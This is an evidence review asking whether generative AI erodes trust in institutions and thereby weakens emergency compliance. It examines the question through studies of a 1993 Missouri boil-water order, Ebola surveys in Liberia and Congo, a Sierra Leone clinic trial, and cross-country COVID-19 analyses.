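# Does AI-Driven Loss of Trust in Institutions Weaken Crisis Response?

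## The question and the chain of claims behind it

Institutional trust is people's willingness to rely on a government, health agency, news outlet or other public body without checking each of its statements. Its importance is clearest in an emergency, when officials ask many people to do something inconvenient at short notice and cannot force most of them to comply. Since late 2022, generative AI (software that produces new material on request) has let almost anyone make convincing text, images and speech, and more recently video. Some researchers expect large amounts of such material to reduce trust. If they are right, the next epidemic or hurricane could kill more people because fewer people believe the warnings. This argument has several steps, and the evidence is much stronger for some than for others.

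An order to boil water is among the simplest kinds of emergency guidance. In 1993 the city of Gideon, Missouri, which had 1,100 inhabitants and did not chlorinate its water, had an outbreak of salmonella, a bacterium that causes severe diarrhoea. Boiling kills salmonella, so the remedy was cheap and effective. But contaminated water looks like any other water, so residents had to take officials' word that they needed to boil it. Angulo, Tippen and colleagues (1997) found in *A community waterborne outbreak of salmonellosis* that in 31% of city households somebody drank unboiled water after hearing of the order, and at least a dozen of those people later fell ill. The outbreak sickened more than 650 people in and around the city and killed seven.

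Disbelief was only part of the problem, making up 25% of the reasons people gave for not complying, against 44% for forgetting. The systematic review *Communication about environmental health risks* reports that another 17% had not understood that ice also had to be made with boiled water, and that the first notice neither gave a reason for the order nor mentioned any illness. A quarter of 31% is about 8%, so disbelief may be why roughly one household in twelve did not comply. Norwegian figures show a similar pattern. In the survey behind *Compliance with water advisories after water outages in Norway*, 67% of respondents had received the municipality's notice and 72% of those used safe water, which comes to 49% of all respondents. Those who ignored the advice mostly thought that tap water was safe once it ran clear. People need to believe an order for it to work, but those who believe it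 may still fail to follow it for many other reasons.

### Terms

Compliance means following emergency guidance or rules, for example by boiling water, staying home, getting vaccinated, evacuating, or allowing a safe burial for a relative who has died of an infectious disease. Crisis response capacity is a society's broader ability to detect an emergency, agree that it is real, decide what to do and get enough people to do it in time.

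Information degradation means that it becomes harder for people to find accurate information and tell it from false information. The number of fakes in circulation is a poor measure of it, because many fakes are harmless if nobody sees them and a single forged evacuation map could do great harm at a critical moment.

Researchers measure institutional trust separately from interpersonal trust, the belief that most other people can be trusted. The two can affect compliance in opposite ways. *Trust and the Coronavirus Pandemic* (Devine, Gaskell and colleagues, 2021), a review of twelve early studies, describes American counties where higher interpersonal trust went with lower compliance, apparently because people followed the example of neighbours who opposed the rules.

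Trust is also an attitude, and people can hold it toward a body that doesn't deserve it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* distinguishes justified trust, which rests on good evidence, from well-grounded trust, which is placed in someone who really is trustworthy. The well-grounded sense counts most in emergencies, since a bad order misleads people even when they have good reasons to believe it. Warranted trust, then, is trust in a body that is in fact competent and honest on the matter at hand. The definition includes "on the matter at hand" because trust usually takes the form "A trusts B to do X". Someone can trust a government to forecast storms but not to spend money honestly.

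### Four links

The worry about AI and emergencies joins four claims:

1. AI degrades the information people rely on.
2. Degraded information lowers institutional trust.
3. Lower trust lowers compliance with emergency guidance.
4. Lower compliance makes the outcome worse.

Ferrara (2026), in *The Generative AI Paradox*, argues for the first half of the chain. Forgery used to take skill and time, so many institutions accepted a familiar voice, a face on a call or an official-looking document as proof. Generative AI removes both requirements. Ferrara expects societies to drift into either credulity, where people believe convincing fabrications, or cynicism, where they believe nothing, even true evidence. Cynicism also makes lying easier, because liars can dismiss a genuine recording as fake (the "liar's dividend"). Ferrara supports this with cases and reasoning but does not measure trust.

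In early 2024, an employee in Hong Kong joined what looked like a video meeting with senior colleagues and then sent large sums to the fraudsters who had fabricated it. The case is good evidence that AI can deceive people but no evidence that it lowers trust, because the fraud depended on the employee's trust being intact. A forged evacuation notice in a health agency's name would likewise do the most damage among people who trust the agency. This kind of harm weakens a crisis response without first reducing trust, so it has to be counted separately.

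Each claim needs its own kind of evidence. Showing that AI degrades information requires evidence that the truth has become harder to find or recognise, and that AI is the cause. The best evidence that degraded information lowers trust is an experiment that randomly assigns some people to see AI-made material or learn how common it is, then compares their ratings of institutions with those of a control group. Any drop in trust should also last more than a few hours. Trust could well rise instead, because people who can no longer judge a video for themselves might rely more on official sources. The claim about compliance needs records of what people with more and less trust did, controlling for other differences between them. The claim about outcomes depends on whether the guidance was right and how many people had to follow it for it to work.

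The strengths of the links multiply. Let $\Delta T$ be the fall in trust that AI causes, $c$ the compliance lost for each point of trust, and $d$ the harm done by each lost point of compliance. The harm is then

$$H = \Delta T \times c \times d.$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI lowers trust by two points on a 100-point scale and that each point of trust is worth half a percentage point of compliance. Compliance then falls by one percentage point. If trust mattered twice as much for compliance, the loss would be two percentage points. But if AI does not change trust, $\Delta T$ is zero and so is the harm, whatever the value of $c$. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) states the general rule in discussing a different chain, from AI failures to human extinction: "Evidence supporting one step does not automatically support the entire pathway." Here, evidence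 that trust matters in a crisis does not support the claim that AI reduces trust. The two claims are easy to confuse because researchers have studied trust and compliance through several epidemics but have studied AI and trust for only a few years.

### How researchers test the links

Nearly all measures of trust come from surveys. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich democracies, asks people how much they trust their national government on a scale from 0 to 10 and counts answers from 6 to 10 as high or moderately high trust. Pollsters in the United States ask how often one can trust "the government in Washington to do what is right". Percentages from the two questions are not comparable. To compare results across such scales, statisticians often convert them into standard deviations, which measure how far values typically lie from their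 average. In surveys of compliance, people also overstate how well they followed the rules. Devine and colleagues mention a Danish survey early in the COVID-19 pandemic in which 30% of respondents said they had isolated for the entire epidemic.

Researchers can compare countries to see whether those with more trust came through an emergency better, as they did for COVID-19 in 177 countries. Such a correlation may reflect a confounder, a third factor that affects both. Corruption is an obvious candidate. In the latest OECD survey, 28% of people who named corruption among their country's three biggest problems had high or moderately high trust in the national government, compared with 40% of all respondents. Corruption can also leave hospitals without staff and supplies, so a corrupt country could have low trust and many deaths even if trust had no effect on deaths. Researchers try to remove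 confounders by comparing countries that are similar in corruption, wealth, age and so on, but they can do this only for factors that somebody has measured.

The other standard problem is reverse causation, since the outcome may be changing people's trust. Devine and colleagues found plenty of this in the pandemic. Trust in governments rose in many countries after the first outbreaks, while Spaniards who had the disease, or saw it in a close friend or relative, trusted political institutions less. A survey taken during a crisis therefore mixes the trust people had beforehand with changes caused by the crisis.

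Comparing groups before and after an event avoids much of this problem. Long, Chen and Rohla (2020), in *Political Storms*, used location data from 2.7 million smartphones in Florida and Texas to see who left home ahead of Hurricane Irma in September 2017, and inferred each owner's likely vote from the 2016 presidential result in the home precinct. In Florida, 45% of likely Clinton voters evacuated, compared with 34% of likely Trump voters. The gap held among neighbours within 150 metres of each other, which suggests it did not come only from where the two groups live, and no such gap had appeared in earlier hurricanes. According to daily figures in UCLA Anderson Review's *Amid Unfounded ‘Hurricane Skepticism,’ Trump Voters Were Less Likely to Evacuate*, the two groups left at about the same rate until 5 September, when Rush Limbaugh, then the most popular talk-radio host in America, told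 listeners that hurricane warnings served a climate-change agenda. The gap opened afterwards and was widest on 6 and 7 September. Any other explanation would have to involve something that happened that week and affected mainly one party's voters.

Long and colleagues did not measure trust, and they left local evacuation orders out of the analysis, so the step from the broadcast to disbelief is an inference, though a fair one. Their result is probably the clearest reason to take the second half of the chain seriously in a disaster, but it came from a well-known broadcaster, without AI.

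### Trust before and since generative AI

The longest national series comes from the United States, where *Public Trust in Government* (Bell, 2025) compiles every poll since 1958 for the Pew Research Center. The share of Americans who trusted the federal government to do what is right always or most of the time was 73% in 1958 and 77% in 1964. It fell during the Vietnam War, Watergate and the economic troubles of the 1970s, to about a quarter by 1980. It recovered in the mid-1980s and late 1990s, reached 60% in one poll a month after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and fell again during the Iraq War and the financial crisis.

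| Date | Share of Americans trusting the federal government |
| --- | --- |
| October 1964 | 77% |
| December 1974 | 36% |
| October 1980 | 25% |
| October 2001 | 60% |
| May 2022 | 20% |
| May 2024 | 22% |
| September 2025 | 17% |

ChatGPT, the first generative AI tool to reach a mass public, came out in November 2022. By May of that year, trust had already fallen 57 of the 60 points it lost between 1964 and 2025. The remaining three points are smaller than the usual variation between polls, and much smaller than the effect of an election. Between May 2024 and September 2025, as the presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican, trust fell from 35% to 9% among Democrats and rose from 11% to 26% among Republicans. Answers to this question depend heavily on whether people like the party in power, which may have little to do with whether they would obey a flood warning.

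Trust has also collapsed in other countries for reasons unrelated to AI. The share of Greeks who tended to trust their government fell from over 50% in 2004 to 7% in 2012, during an economic depression. The trend across countries is milder. *A Crisis of Political Trust?* (Valgarðsson, Jennings and colleagues, 2025) pooled 3,377 surveys from 143 countries between 1958 and 2019. It found that trust in representative institutions, such as parliaments, had generally declined in recent decades, while trust in "implementing" institutions, such as the police, had held steady or risen. Implementing institutions give and carry out a large share of emergency orders, so a headline about falling trust in government can overstate the danger to crisis response.

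The latest OECD figures cover the generative AI period. OECD's *Drivers of trust over time* (2026) uses surveys from 33 member countries, run mostly between September and November 2025, in which 40% of people had high or moderately high trust in their national government and 43% had low or no trust. In the 18 countries with figures for every wave, the share with high or moderately high trust was 43.2% in 2021, 40.8% in 2023 and 42.7% in 2025. Trust changed far more in individual countries, rising 22 points in Japan between 2021 and 2025 and falling in Chile, Greece and the Slovak Republic after 2023. People in all these countries had access to much the same AI tools, which suggests that national politics and economics drove most of the changes. In 2025, 51% of people thought it likely that public institutions would be ready to protect lives in a large emergency, a share that has barely changed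 since 2023. Women, younger adults and people with little formal education were less trusting, according to the OECD press release *Trust steadies but people still do not feel heard* (2026).

Generative AI could therefore have caused only a fall in trust beyond the earlier one, and the averages up to late 2025 show no visible additional fall. They don't rule out an effect, though. Trust might have recovered further without AI, the tools have improved considerably since those surveys, and a loss of trust in particular sources, such as online video or news sites, may not change how people answer a question about the national government.

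### When distrust protects

A fall in trust is not always a loss, although all of this treats it as one. Stoker, Jennings and Norris challenge that assumption in *Is a Crisis of Trust Necessarily a Bad Thing?*, and Devine and colleagues call trust double-edged because people with too much of it may believe that a government is managing an epidemic well when it is not. Two early pandemic studies in their review fit that concern. European countries with higher trust brought in restrictions later, and people who trusted their government more thought the virus less dangerous.

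Residents of Gideon made both kinds of mistake. Before the boil-water order, those who trusted the tap were drinking from a contaminated system, and afterward those who disbelieved the notice kept drinking. The safest person in the city was suspicious of the water but believed the warning, which takes judgment about each claim rather than a high or low level of trust in general. A drop in trust therefore harms a crisis response only when people lose trust in sound guidance, and losing trust in a dishonest or incompetent body may save lives. By this reasoning, the cynicism Ferrara describes is dangerous because someone who has decided that nothing official can be believed will doubt the false assurance and the boil-water notice alike.

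## Ebola in Liberia, Sierra Leone and North Kivu, 2014 to 2020

Ebola is a viral disease that spreads through the body fluids of people who are ill with it or have died of it. Between 2014 and 2016 it infected more than 28,000 people in Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone and killed more than 11,000. Another epidemic began in the eastern Democratic Republic of the Congo in 2018 and killed more than 2,000. Many people in both regions had good reason to distrust their government, and researchers ran surveys there during both epidemics. These surveys provide some of the most direct evidence on whether people who trust less also comply less.

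### How Ebola control works

Health workers had no Ebola vaccine in 2014. They had one by 2018, but even with a vaccine they have to find infected people quickly and isolate them. That depends on voluntary cooperation. Someone with a fever has to report it, agree to be isolated, and name the people they have touched so that health workers can watch those people for symptoms (contact tracing). If the patient dies, the family has to let a trained team bury or cremate the body, although custom in much of West Africa is for relatives to wash it.

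Police can enforce a curfew, but they can't easily force a sick person to remember and disclose every contact, and a single missed contact can lead to many new cases. *Cluster of Ebola Virus Disease, Bong and Montserrado Counties, Liberia* describes what happened after a health worker died with symptoms of Ebola. People who distrusted government services tried to prevent the body from being cremated, officials were slow to identify contacts, and the virus kept spreading in two counties.

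Reporting early also helps the patient. *Building Resilient Health Systems* (Christensen, Dube and colleagues, 2020) cites estimates that over 90% of Sierra Leonean patients with no known hospital stay died, compared with under 60% of those admitted to an Ebola treatment or holding centre. The exact figures are doubtful, since people who recovered at home may never have been counted. But families couldn't see this difference. They saw relatives go into a centre and, very often, not come out, which would have fitted a rumour that the centre was killing people.

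### Distrust and compliance in Monrovia

For *Public health and public trust* (2017), Blair, Morse and Tsai surveyed Liberia's capital between 6 December 2014 and 7 January 2015. Interviewers visited 20 randomly chosen households in each of 78 neighbourhoods and spoke face to face with about 1,570 adults. The response rate was 95%, compared with about 20% for a World Bank phone survey in Liberia at around the same time.

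The survey measured institutional trust with six questions: whether people thought the government was willing to provide health care, whether they thought it was able to, whether they trusted the government in general and the Ministry of Health, and whether they thought each was corrupt. Each trusting answer scored one point, giving a scale from 0 to 6. Scores were low, with only 24% trusting the government, 27% trusting the ministry, and 73% calling the government corrupt.

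The table compares people at the two ends of the scale, after adjusting for neighbourhood, age, education, income and several other characteristics.

| Behaviour or opinion | Least trust | Most trust |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Kept chlorinated water at home | 74% | 85% |
| Avoided physical contact | 80% | 89% |
| Obeyed the night curfew | 87% | 95% |
| Obeyed the ban on public gatherings | 74% | 91% |
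| Used hand sanitiser daily | 43% | 50% |
| Supported the curfew | 61% | 91% |
| Supported the ban on gatherings | 76% | 97% |
| Supported travel restrictions | 56% | 72% |
| Supported burial by health workers | 49% | 63% |
| Supported cremation | 18% | 24% |

The differences on hand sanitiser and cremation are small enough to be due to chance. The rest are consistent, but people with no trust and people with complete trust differed by only about ten percentage points on average across the five behaviours. Because the model is linear, a fall in trust of a tenth of the scale would go with a drop of only about one percentage point in compliance. An increase of one standard deviation in trust went with increases of 0.12 to 0.15 standard deviations in compliance and 0.18 to 0.22 in support for the rules.

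The link may have been stronger earlier. By December the epidemic was four months past its peak, and most people in Monrovia had seen enough to know that the disease was real. *Building Credibility and Cooperation in Low-Trust Settings* (Tsai, Morse and Blair, 2020) reports that 38% of people in the same survey said that in July they had thought Ebola was a lie told to bring in foreign money. People who believe that have little reason to obey the rules, but nobody surveyed them in July, so any estimate of the harm their disbelief did would be a guess.

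Distrustful people understood the disease about as well as trusting people did. People at the bottom of the trust scale were no more likely to think that Ebola spread through the air or that drinking salt water cured it, and they could name slightly more of the ways it spreads. The most trusting were more likely to hold one false belief, that people can pass on Ebola before they have symptoms (67% against 57%). Blair and colleagues conclude that people who refused to comply may have understood the disease but doubted the government's competence or honesty. If so, a campaign that only supplied facts about the disease would have had little effect on them.

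Trust in international aid organisations was much higher, at 73%, but was not associated with greater compliance. This casts some doubt on the idea that people who stop believing their government can simply switch to another trusted source, at least where the government makes the rules.

Here too, the epidemic probably lowered trust while low trust prolonged the epidemic. People who had lost jobs, gone without medical care, known a victim or seen bodies in the street trusted the government less. Respondents eager to please an interviewer might also have claimed both to trust the government and to obey it, which would make the link between trust and compliance look stronger than it was. On the other hand, interviewers avoided households with known or suspected Ebola, whose members may have been among the most distrustful.

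### North Kivu in 2018

North Kivu is a Congolese province on the border with Uganda and Rwanda that has seen two regional wars and years of fighting between the army and militias. Patrick Vinck and Phuong Pham of Harvard were already polling people there about security when Ebola broke out in August 2018, and in September they added questions on the disease. They and their colleagues published the results in *The Lancet Infectious Diseases* the next year. According to Harvard Gazette's *Inoculating against misinformation* (2019), 230 of the 961 respondents (24%) did not believe Ebola was real, 33% thought someone had fabricated the outbreak for money, and 36% thought someone had fabricated it to destabilise the region. About 36%, or 349 people, trusted local authorities to represent their interests. The Gazette, apparently by mistake, gives this figure as the share who did not trust them.

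Vinck and colleagues found that people with low trust in institutions, and people who believed the rumours, were less likely to say they would accept an Ebola vaccine or seek formal medical care. Of all respondents, 372 (39%) said they would refuse the vaccine. This repeats the Monrovia pattern in a different country, and vaccination matters more than using hand sanitiser, but respondents reported only what they intended to do.

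The percentages are uncertain. Oppenheim, Lidow and colleagues (2019), in *Knowledge and beliefs about Ebola virus in a conflict-affected area*, polled 658 people in North Kivu by text message at almost the same time and found that 83% trusted health workers and 85% would take the vaccine, against 61.5% and 63.3% in Vinck's survey. Vinck's interviewers visited households in the cities of Beni and Butembo, while the text messages reached a wider area but only people who owned a phone and could read. Schooling may explain some of the link between trust and willingness to be vaccinated. Among Vinck's respondents, 56% of those who had not finished primary school trusted health workers and 57% would take the vaccine, compared with 67% and 71% of those who had finished secondary school.

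Denying that Ebola existed was also much less common than resenting the people fighting it. *Social resistance drives persistent transmission of Ebola virus disease* covers a survey of 670 people in eastern Congo in November 2018, three-quarters of them students. In the survey, 12% denied that the disease existed, but 72% agreed with at least one statement of dissatisfaction or mistrust. People had some grounds for mistrust, because health workers regularly travelled to dangerous areas with armed escorts, and soldiers had committed some of the violence against civilians in the province.

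*On the coloniality of global public health* objects to how journalists and officials used Vinck's survey. It argues that they turned a correlation into a causal claim and portrayed Congolese people as spreading Ebola through their own false beliefs. The objection is right about the causal claim but applies less well to Vinck, who told the Gazette that massacres in the region had been ignored and that this "fueled the mistrust early on".

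The consequences were serious whatever the cause. Attackers partly destroyed treatment centres in two cities, and Doctors Without Borders withdrew from them in early 2019. Around that time, 40% of Ebola deaths were still happening outside medical centres. Health workers could not link 35% of new cases to any known case, so contact tracing had missed the people who infected them.

### A trial that began before the epidemic

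A trial in Sierra Leone came close to testing the effect of raising people's trust at random before an epidemic. Lowering trust at random to test its effect would be unethical. In 2011 Christensen and colleagues, working with the government and three aid organisations, sorted 254 government clinics into groups of three similar clinics and randomly assigned each clinic in a group to one of three conditions. The trial was about ordinary health care, and they finished surveying in June 2013, before the country's first Ebola case in May 2014.

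In 85 clinics, facilitators brought patients and staff together to discuss a scorecard on local health. Patients complained about rude nurses, and nurses complained that mothers stayed away. The two sides signed an agreement on what each would do and held follow-up meetings after one, three and nine months. Another 85 clinics entered a competition in which the best and most improved in each district won a plaque or a wall clock. The remaining 84 carried on as before. Neither programme gave clinics extra money, drugs or staff.

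Both programmes had an effect before Ebola arrived. People near the participating clinics used government clinics about 7% more when they needed care, and their satisfaction rose by a tenth of a standard deviation. Where patients and staff had met, deaths of children under five fell by 38%. So people had some reason to trust these clinics more.

The researchers counted suspected Ebola cases in the government's database from September 2014 to April 2015, in the 160 small administrative areas that contained exactly one clinic from the trial. Areas with either programme reported 62% more cases than control areas, including people who turned out not to have Ebola. About one in four reported patients died in control areas, compared with one in seven in areas with either programme. J-PAL's *Health Care Communities Can Count On* (2021), a policy summary of the trial, puts the figure at about one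 in ten where patients and staff had met. The death figures are weaker evidence than the case counts, because a programme that changes who reports also changes how sick the reported patients are.

Programme areas could have reported more cases because they had more Ebola. Random assignment makes that unlikely on average, but Ebola comes in clusters, and a few large outbreaks could have occurred mostly in programme areas by chance. The raw counts are consistent with this, since laboratories confirmed 248 cases in the 106 programme areas and 21 in the 54 control areas. Christensen and colleagues reply that reports of people who tested negative rose too, that programme areas were if anything slightly farther from the first known cases, and that the overall result holds when any two of the matched groups are dropped. They also say that the ratio of confirmed to total cases did not differ, but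 in the raw totals it was 16% in programme areas and 4% in control areas.

Excluding confirmed cases leaves about 12 reports per area with a programme and 9 without, a difference of roughly a third. Some of that difference could still come from nearby outbreaks frightening people into being tested. A third is still a large gain from some meetings and a few wall clocks, and it seems a safer estimate than 62% of how much more willing people became to come forward.

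It is less certain that trust produced the gain, because the trial randomised the programmes rather than trust itself. The researchers argue that the programmes worked by raising confidence in the clinics, and they did find that people came to rate Western medicine more highly relative to traditional healers. But people might also have gone to the clinic with a fever because they had got into the habit of going or had met the nurse. The gain also seems large for trust alone to explain, since satisfaction rose by only a tenth of a standard deviation, and in Monrovia a difference of one standard deviation in trust went with a difference of only 0.15 in compliance. Confidence in a nearby clinic may matter far more for reporting a fever than trust in the national government does for obeying a curfew, or the programmes may have worked partly in other ways. Both are probably true to some extent.

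### Going door to door in Liberia

Liberia's government tried to repair trust during the epidemic. From June 2014 the Ministry of Health sent its own staff from house to house, where they met disbelief and violence. One rumour was that the government was sending strangers to poison wells. Officials soon stopped sending staff and instead recruited volunteers to visit households in their own communities, giving them a day or two of training and a ministry T-shirt, vest or badge.

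Tsai and colleagues used the Monrovia survey to compare people who remembered a visit from government health workers, about 40% of the sample, with people in the same community who did not. Those who remembered a visit were 9 percentage points more likely to trust the Ministry of Health and 8 points less likely to call it corrupt. They were also 10 points less likely to have attended a banned gathering in the past two weeks and 26 points more likely to support burial by government workers. The two groups did not differ in whether they broke the curfew or thought the ministry could provide good care.

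Because the visits weren't assigned at random, the comparison works only if the volunteers, who were told to call at every house but couldn't reach them all, missed people more or less by accident. Several checks support this. Visited and unvisited people had voted similarly in 2011, and those who trusted the government in December were no more likely than others to be visited over the following three months.

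The most useful check is a follow-up by phone in March 2015 with 610 of the same people. Trust in the ministry rose about 10 points more among those visited since the first survey than among those not visited. This is close to the original estimate, though only borderline significant with the smaller sample. The overall index of trust in government also rose, by 5 points on a 100-point scale, but the effect on the ministry's reputation for corruption disappeared. The follow-up accounts for fixed differences between the groups, such as a habit of giving agreeable answers. It doesn't rule out that people whose opinion of the government was improving became more willing to open the door, or more likely to remember doing so.

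In more than 80 interviews, the researchers heard that neighbours succeeded where officials had failed because residents could watch them and punish them if they lied. Over several weeks, residents could see that a volunteer showed no sign of new money, which counted against the rumour that everyone in the campaign was profiting from Ebola. Some volunteers deliberately made themselves easier to punish by handing out their phone numbers or taking residents to see where the volunteers lived. Familiarity doesn't seem to explain their success, since only 30% of the people visited had known the volunteer beforehand, and the volunteers also got stones and insults at first. Tsai told MIT News that the volunteers "were like guarantors for a loan", with the government as the borrower.

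The interviewees were involved in the campaign and naturally thought it had worked, and the researchers concentrated on communities with a lot of outreach. Their account is plausible, but they did not test it against another explanation. It still matters for information degradation. The volunteers were credible because people knew where to find them if they lied, which is not true of the people behind anonymous online accounts.

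### Where the distrust came from

Liberians and Congolese had learned to distrust their governments through war, corruption and neglect long before the first rumour about Ebola. In the Monrovia data, the hardship most closely tied to low trust was having seen dead bodies waiting for collection, which was direct evidence that the state was failing. The same history affects the epidemic that began in eastern Congo in May 2026. *How mistrust emerged in real time in the Bundibugyo virus disease outbreak* (Park, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) traces mistrust there to memories of corruption, violence and unequal benefit in earlier epidemics.

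Rumours still did damage, and social media could spread them. *Local perspectives on Ebola during its tenth outbreak in DR Congo*, based on interviews across the country, found conspiracy theories even among political leaders and highly educated people, who could pass them on to their followers. None of the surveys here compared the effects of media use and lived experience, so the conclusion that experience mattered more is a judgement. It is based on two facts: people were distrustful before the rumours began, and distrustful people in Monrovia did not lack correct information. A rumour that the government is poisoning wells takes hold only among people who already think the government capable of it. AI can make such a rumour easier to produce and more convincing, and would presumably do most harm where people already have that suspicion.

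Trust also recovered faster than this history might suggest. As the epidemic wound down between December 2014 and March 2015, the share of Monrovians who thought the Ministry of Health could provide good care rose by about 20 points, even among those who had no new visit. *Trust, and distrust, of Ebola Treatment Centers* (Richards, Mokuwa and colleagues, 2019) found that families in Sierra Leone who dealt directly with a treatment centre came to think better of it. In Beni, where local people had joined the response, 82% said in December 2018 that they would accept the vaccine, and new cases had fallen almost to zero. In Butembo, where infection rates were high, 38% would accept it. Two cities can't show whether acceptance reduced cases or falling cases increased acceptance, though probably both happened.

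Months are a long time in an epidemic, though. Liberia's campaign began in June 2014, but its first version failed. Cases peaked around August, before most of the measured gains in trust. The Sierra Leonean clinics had worked on building trust a year before the virus arrived.

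## COVID-19 across 177 countries

The Ebola surveys compared people living under the same government and mostly recorded what those people said they did. COVID-19 reached nearly every country within a few months, so researchers could compare infection rates between countries. *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* (Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues, 2022), published in *The Lancet*, is the best-known comparison and covers 177 countries from January 2020 to September 2021. The researchers asked why some rich countries with good hospitals and detailed pandemic plans had fared worse than poorer countries without them, and concluded that trust had mattered more than plans.

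### How the comparison works

Official case counts depend on how much a country tests, and testing found only about 7% of infections worldwide, according to *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness*. Bollyky and colleagues therefore used estimates from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME) at the University of Washington. IHME's modellers start from deaths, hospital patients and reported cases. They raise a country's COVID-19 death count if its deaths from all causes rose by more than the official count can explain, and then work backwards to infections. If antibody surveys suggest that three in every 1,000 infected people die, 3,000 deaths imply a million infections. For countries without antibody surveys, the modellers predict this ratio from other national characteristics.

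The resulting estimates run from 1 infection per 1,000 people in China to 988 in Afghanistan, with a world average of 433. Some are very uncertain. The range for Afghanistan is 507 to 1,111, and the rate can exceed 1,000 because some people catch the virus twice.

The researchers then standardised the infection rates by estimating what each country's rate would have been if the country had been average on several factors its government could not quickly change: the season (measured by the risk of dying from pneumonia, which rises in winter), the share of people living below 100 metres, income per head, population density, and likely earlier exposure to similar viruses from bats. They also standardised the infection-fatality ratio, the share of infected people who die, for age, obesity, smoking and several other risks. Age alone explained 46.7% of the variation in that ratio.

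Finally, they tested 28 indicators one at a time against the standardised figures. The indicators covered pandemic preparedness, health-care capacity, quality of government, and social conditions including trust. At the usual 5% threshold, one or two of the 28 tests would look significant by chance, so the researchers divided 0.05 by 28 and accepted only results with a p-value below 0.0018. They ran the tests separately because many of the indicators rise and fall together and many countries lack data on some of them. The drawback is that the test of trust does not control for corruption or any of the other 26 indicators.

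The study measured interpersonal trust as the share of people who said in the World Values Survey, an international opinion survey, that most people can be trusted. Its measure of trust in government combined that survey's question about confidence in the government with a similar one from the Gallup World Poll.

### Results

None of the preparedness scores predicted infections or the infection-fatality ratio. These included the Global Health Security Index, which rates countries' ability to prevent, detect and respond to epidemics, and the Joint External Evaluation, a similar assessment run by the World Health Organization (WHO). Better health-care capacity was not associated with better results, but trust in government, interpersonal trust and low corruption were associated with fewer infections. Income inequality, trust in science, democracy, populism and government effectiveness had no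 significant link with infections.

| Factor | Share of the variation in infections it explained |
| --- | --- |
| Interpersonal trust | 16.5% |
| Trust in government | 7.4% |
| Share of people living below 100 metres | 5.4% |
| Income per head | 4.2% |
| Season | 2.1% |
| Earlier exposure to similar viruses | 2.1% |
| Population density | 1.8% |
| Unexplained | 60.6% |

The rows add up to 100%, apart from rounding, because the researchers assumed that the factors are independent, which is unlikely for the two kinds of trust. If they overlap, the total counts the overlap twice, and the unexplained share is larger than 60.6%. Even at 60.6%, most of the difference in infections between countries is unexplained.

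The paper's most striking figures come from a thought experiment. Denmark is at about the 75th percentile for both kinds of trust, so roughly three-quarters of countries have less. Suppose each of those countries rose to Denmark's level while the others stayed where they were. The regression relates the logarithm of infections to the logarithm of trust, so for a country moving from trust $T$ to Denmark's level $T_D$,

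$$\frac{\text{new infections}}{\text{old infections}} = \left(\frac{T_D}{T}\right)^{b},$$

where $b$ is the slope the researchers estimated across countries, a negative number. With an invented slope of −0.3, a country with half of Denmark's trust would have 19% fewer infections, and one with nine-tenths of it would have 3% fewer. Adding up every country with the real slopes gives 12.9% fewer infections worldwide for trust in government (the uncertainty interval is 5.7% to 17.8%) and 40.3% fewer for interpersonal trust (24.3% to 51.4%).

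The world had roughly 3.3 billion infections by these estimates, and 3.4 in every 1,000 were fatal, so 12.9% fewer infections would mean about 1.5 million fewer deaths, and 40.3% fewer would mean about 4.6 million. But no country went through the change in trust behind these figures. The calculation assumes that if Peru had Denmark's trust, and nothing else about Peru changed, it would have the infection rate that the regression predicts at that level of trust. Bollyky and colleagues say this holds only if the links are causal, and that they did not design the study to show causes. The uncertainty intervals don't account for the possibility that the links aren't causal.

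### Reasons to doubt the larger number

Only the 12.9% figure concerns institutional trust. The 40.3% figure concerns people's trust in each other, so it can't support an argument about AI and public institutions. AI might also lower trust between people, for instance by making scams more common, but that claim would need its own evidence. The gap between the two figures may be partly due to measurement error. The government trust index uses statistical estimates to fill in missing survey data for some countries, and errors in a measure usually make its links to other factors look weaker than they are.

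Low interpersonal trust was most closely associated with inequality and corruption, and either could be a confounder. But corruption predicted infections less well than trust did, and one would expect it to predict them better if it were the whole explanation. Inequality did not significantly predict infections. Neither alone seems able to explain the link between trust and infections, but a combination of these and other differences between countries might.

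The evidence on how trust may have reduced infections is incomplete too. Bollyky and colleagues examined two possible routes, vaccination and movement. Among upper-middle-income and high-income countries, where vaccines were available, both kinds of trust were associated with higher vaccine coverage by September 2021. For movement, they used smartphone data to find each country's largest drop in travel at any point in 2020 or 2021, and reported that it was linked to low corruption but not to trust. Vaccination cannot fully explain the link between trust and infections, which was already present by mid-October 2020, before any mass vaccination. Either something else, such as mask-wearing or avoiding crowds, reduced infections in the first ten months, or the link was not causal. The largest drop in travel is a crude measure because it may mostly reflect how strict a lockdown was. Comparing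 regions under the same national rules is a better test of whether trust affected movement.

The study also ended in September 2021, so countries that delayed infections rather than preventing them look more successful than they were. *Does Government Trust Matter?* (Wang, 2025) shows that deaths from COVID-19 rose from 2020 to 2022 in nine rich countries, including Denmark, Finland, Norway and Iceland. Delay still saves many lives if vaccines arrive in the meantime, but the number of infections permanently avoided must be smaller than the thought experiment suggests.

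### Other researchers' comparisons

Other analyses used different countries, outcomes and controls, which makes them a useful check. *Trust, state capacity, and the epidemiological mystery of Covid* (Dolan, 2022) re-examined the Lancet infection rates for the Niskanen Center, an American think tank, after commentators had taken up the finding about trust. *The impact of social cohesion and risk communication on excess mortality* (Da Silva, Novaes and colleagues, 2024) is presented as a study of 213 countries, but missing data left between 81 and 107 in its regressions. *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19* (Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues, 2023) is mainly about preparedness but also tested public confidence in government. The last two studies used excess deaths, the number of deaths above what a country would normally expect.

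| Analysis | Countries | Outcome | Link with trust in government or politicians |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bollyky and colleagues | 177 | Estimated infections | Fewer infections |
| Dolan | 152 | The same infection estimates | None |
| Dolan | 152 | Reported deaths | Fewer deaths, after controls |
| Da Silva and colleagues | 107 | The same infection estimates | None |
| Da Silva and colleagues | 81 to 92 | Excess deaths | Fewer by December 2021, none by December 2020 or December 2022 |
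| Wang | OECD members | Reported deaths | Fewer deaths |
| Ledesma and colleagues | 183 | Excess deaths (IHME) | Fewer deaths |

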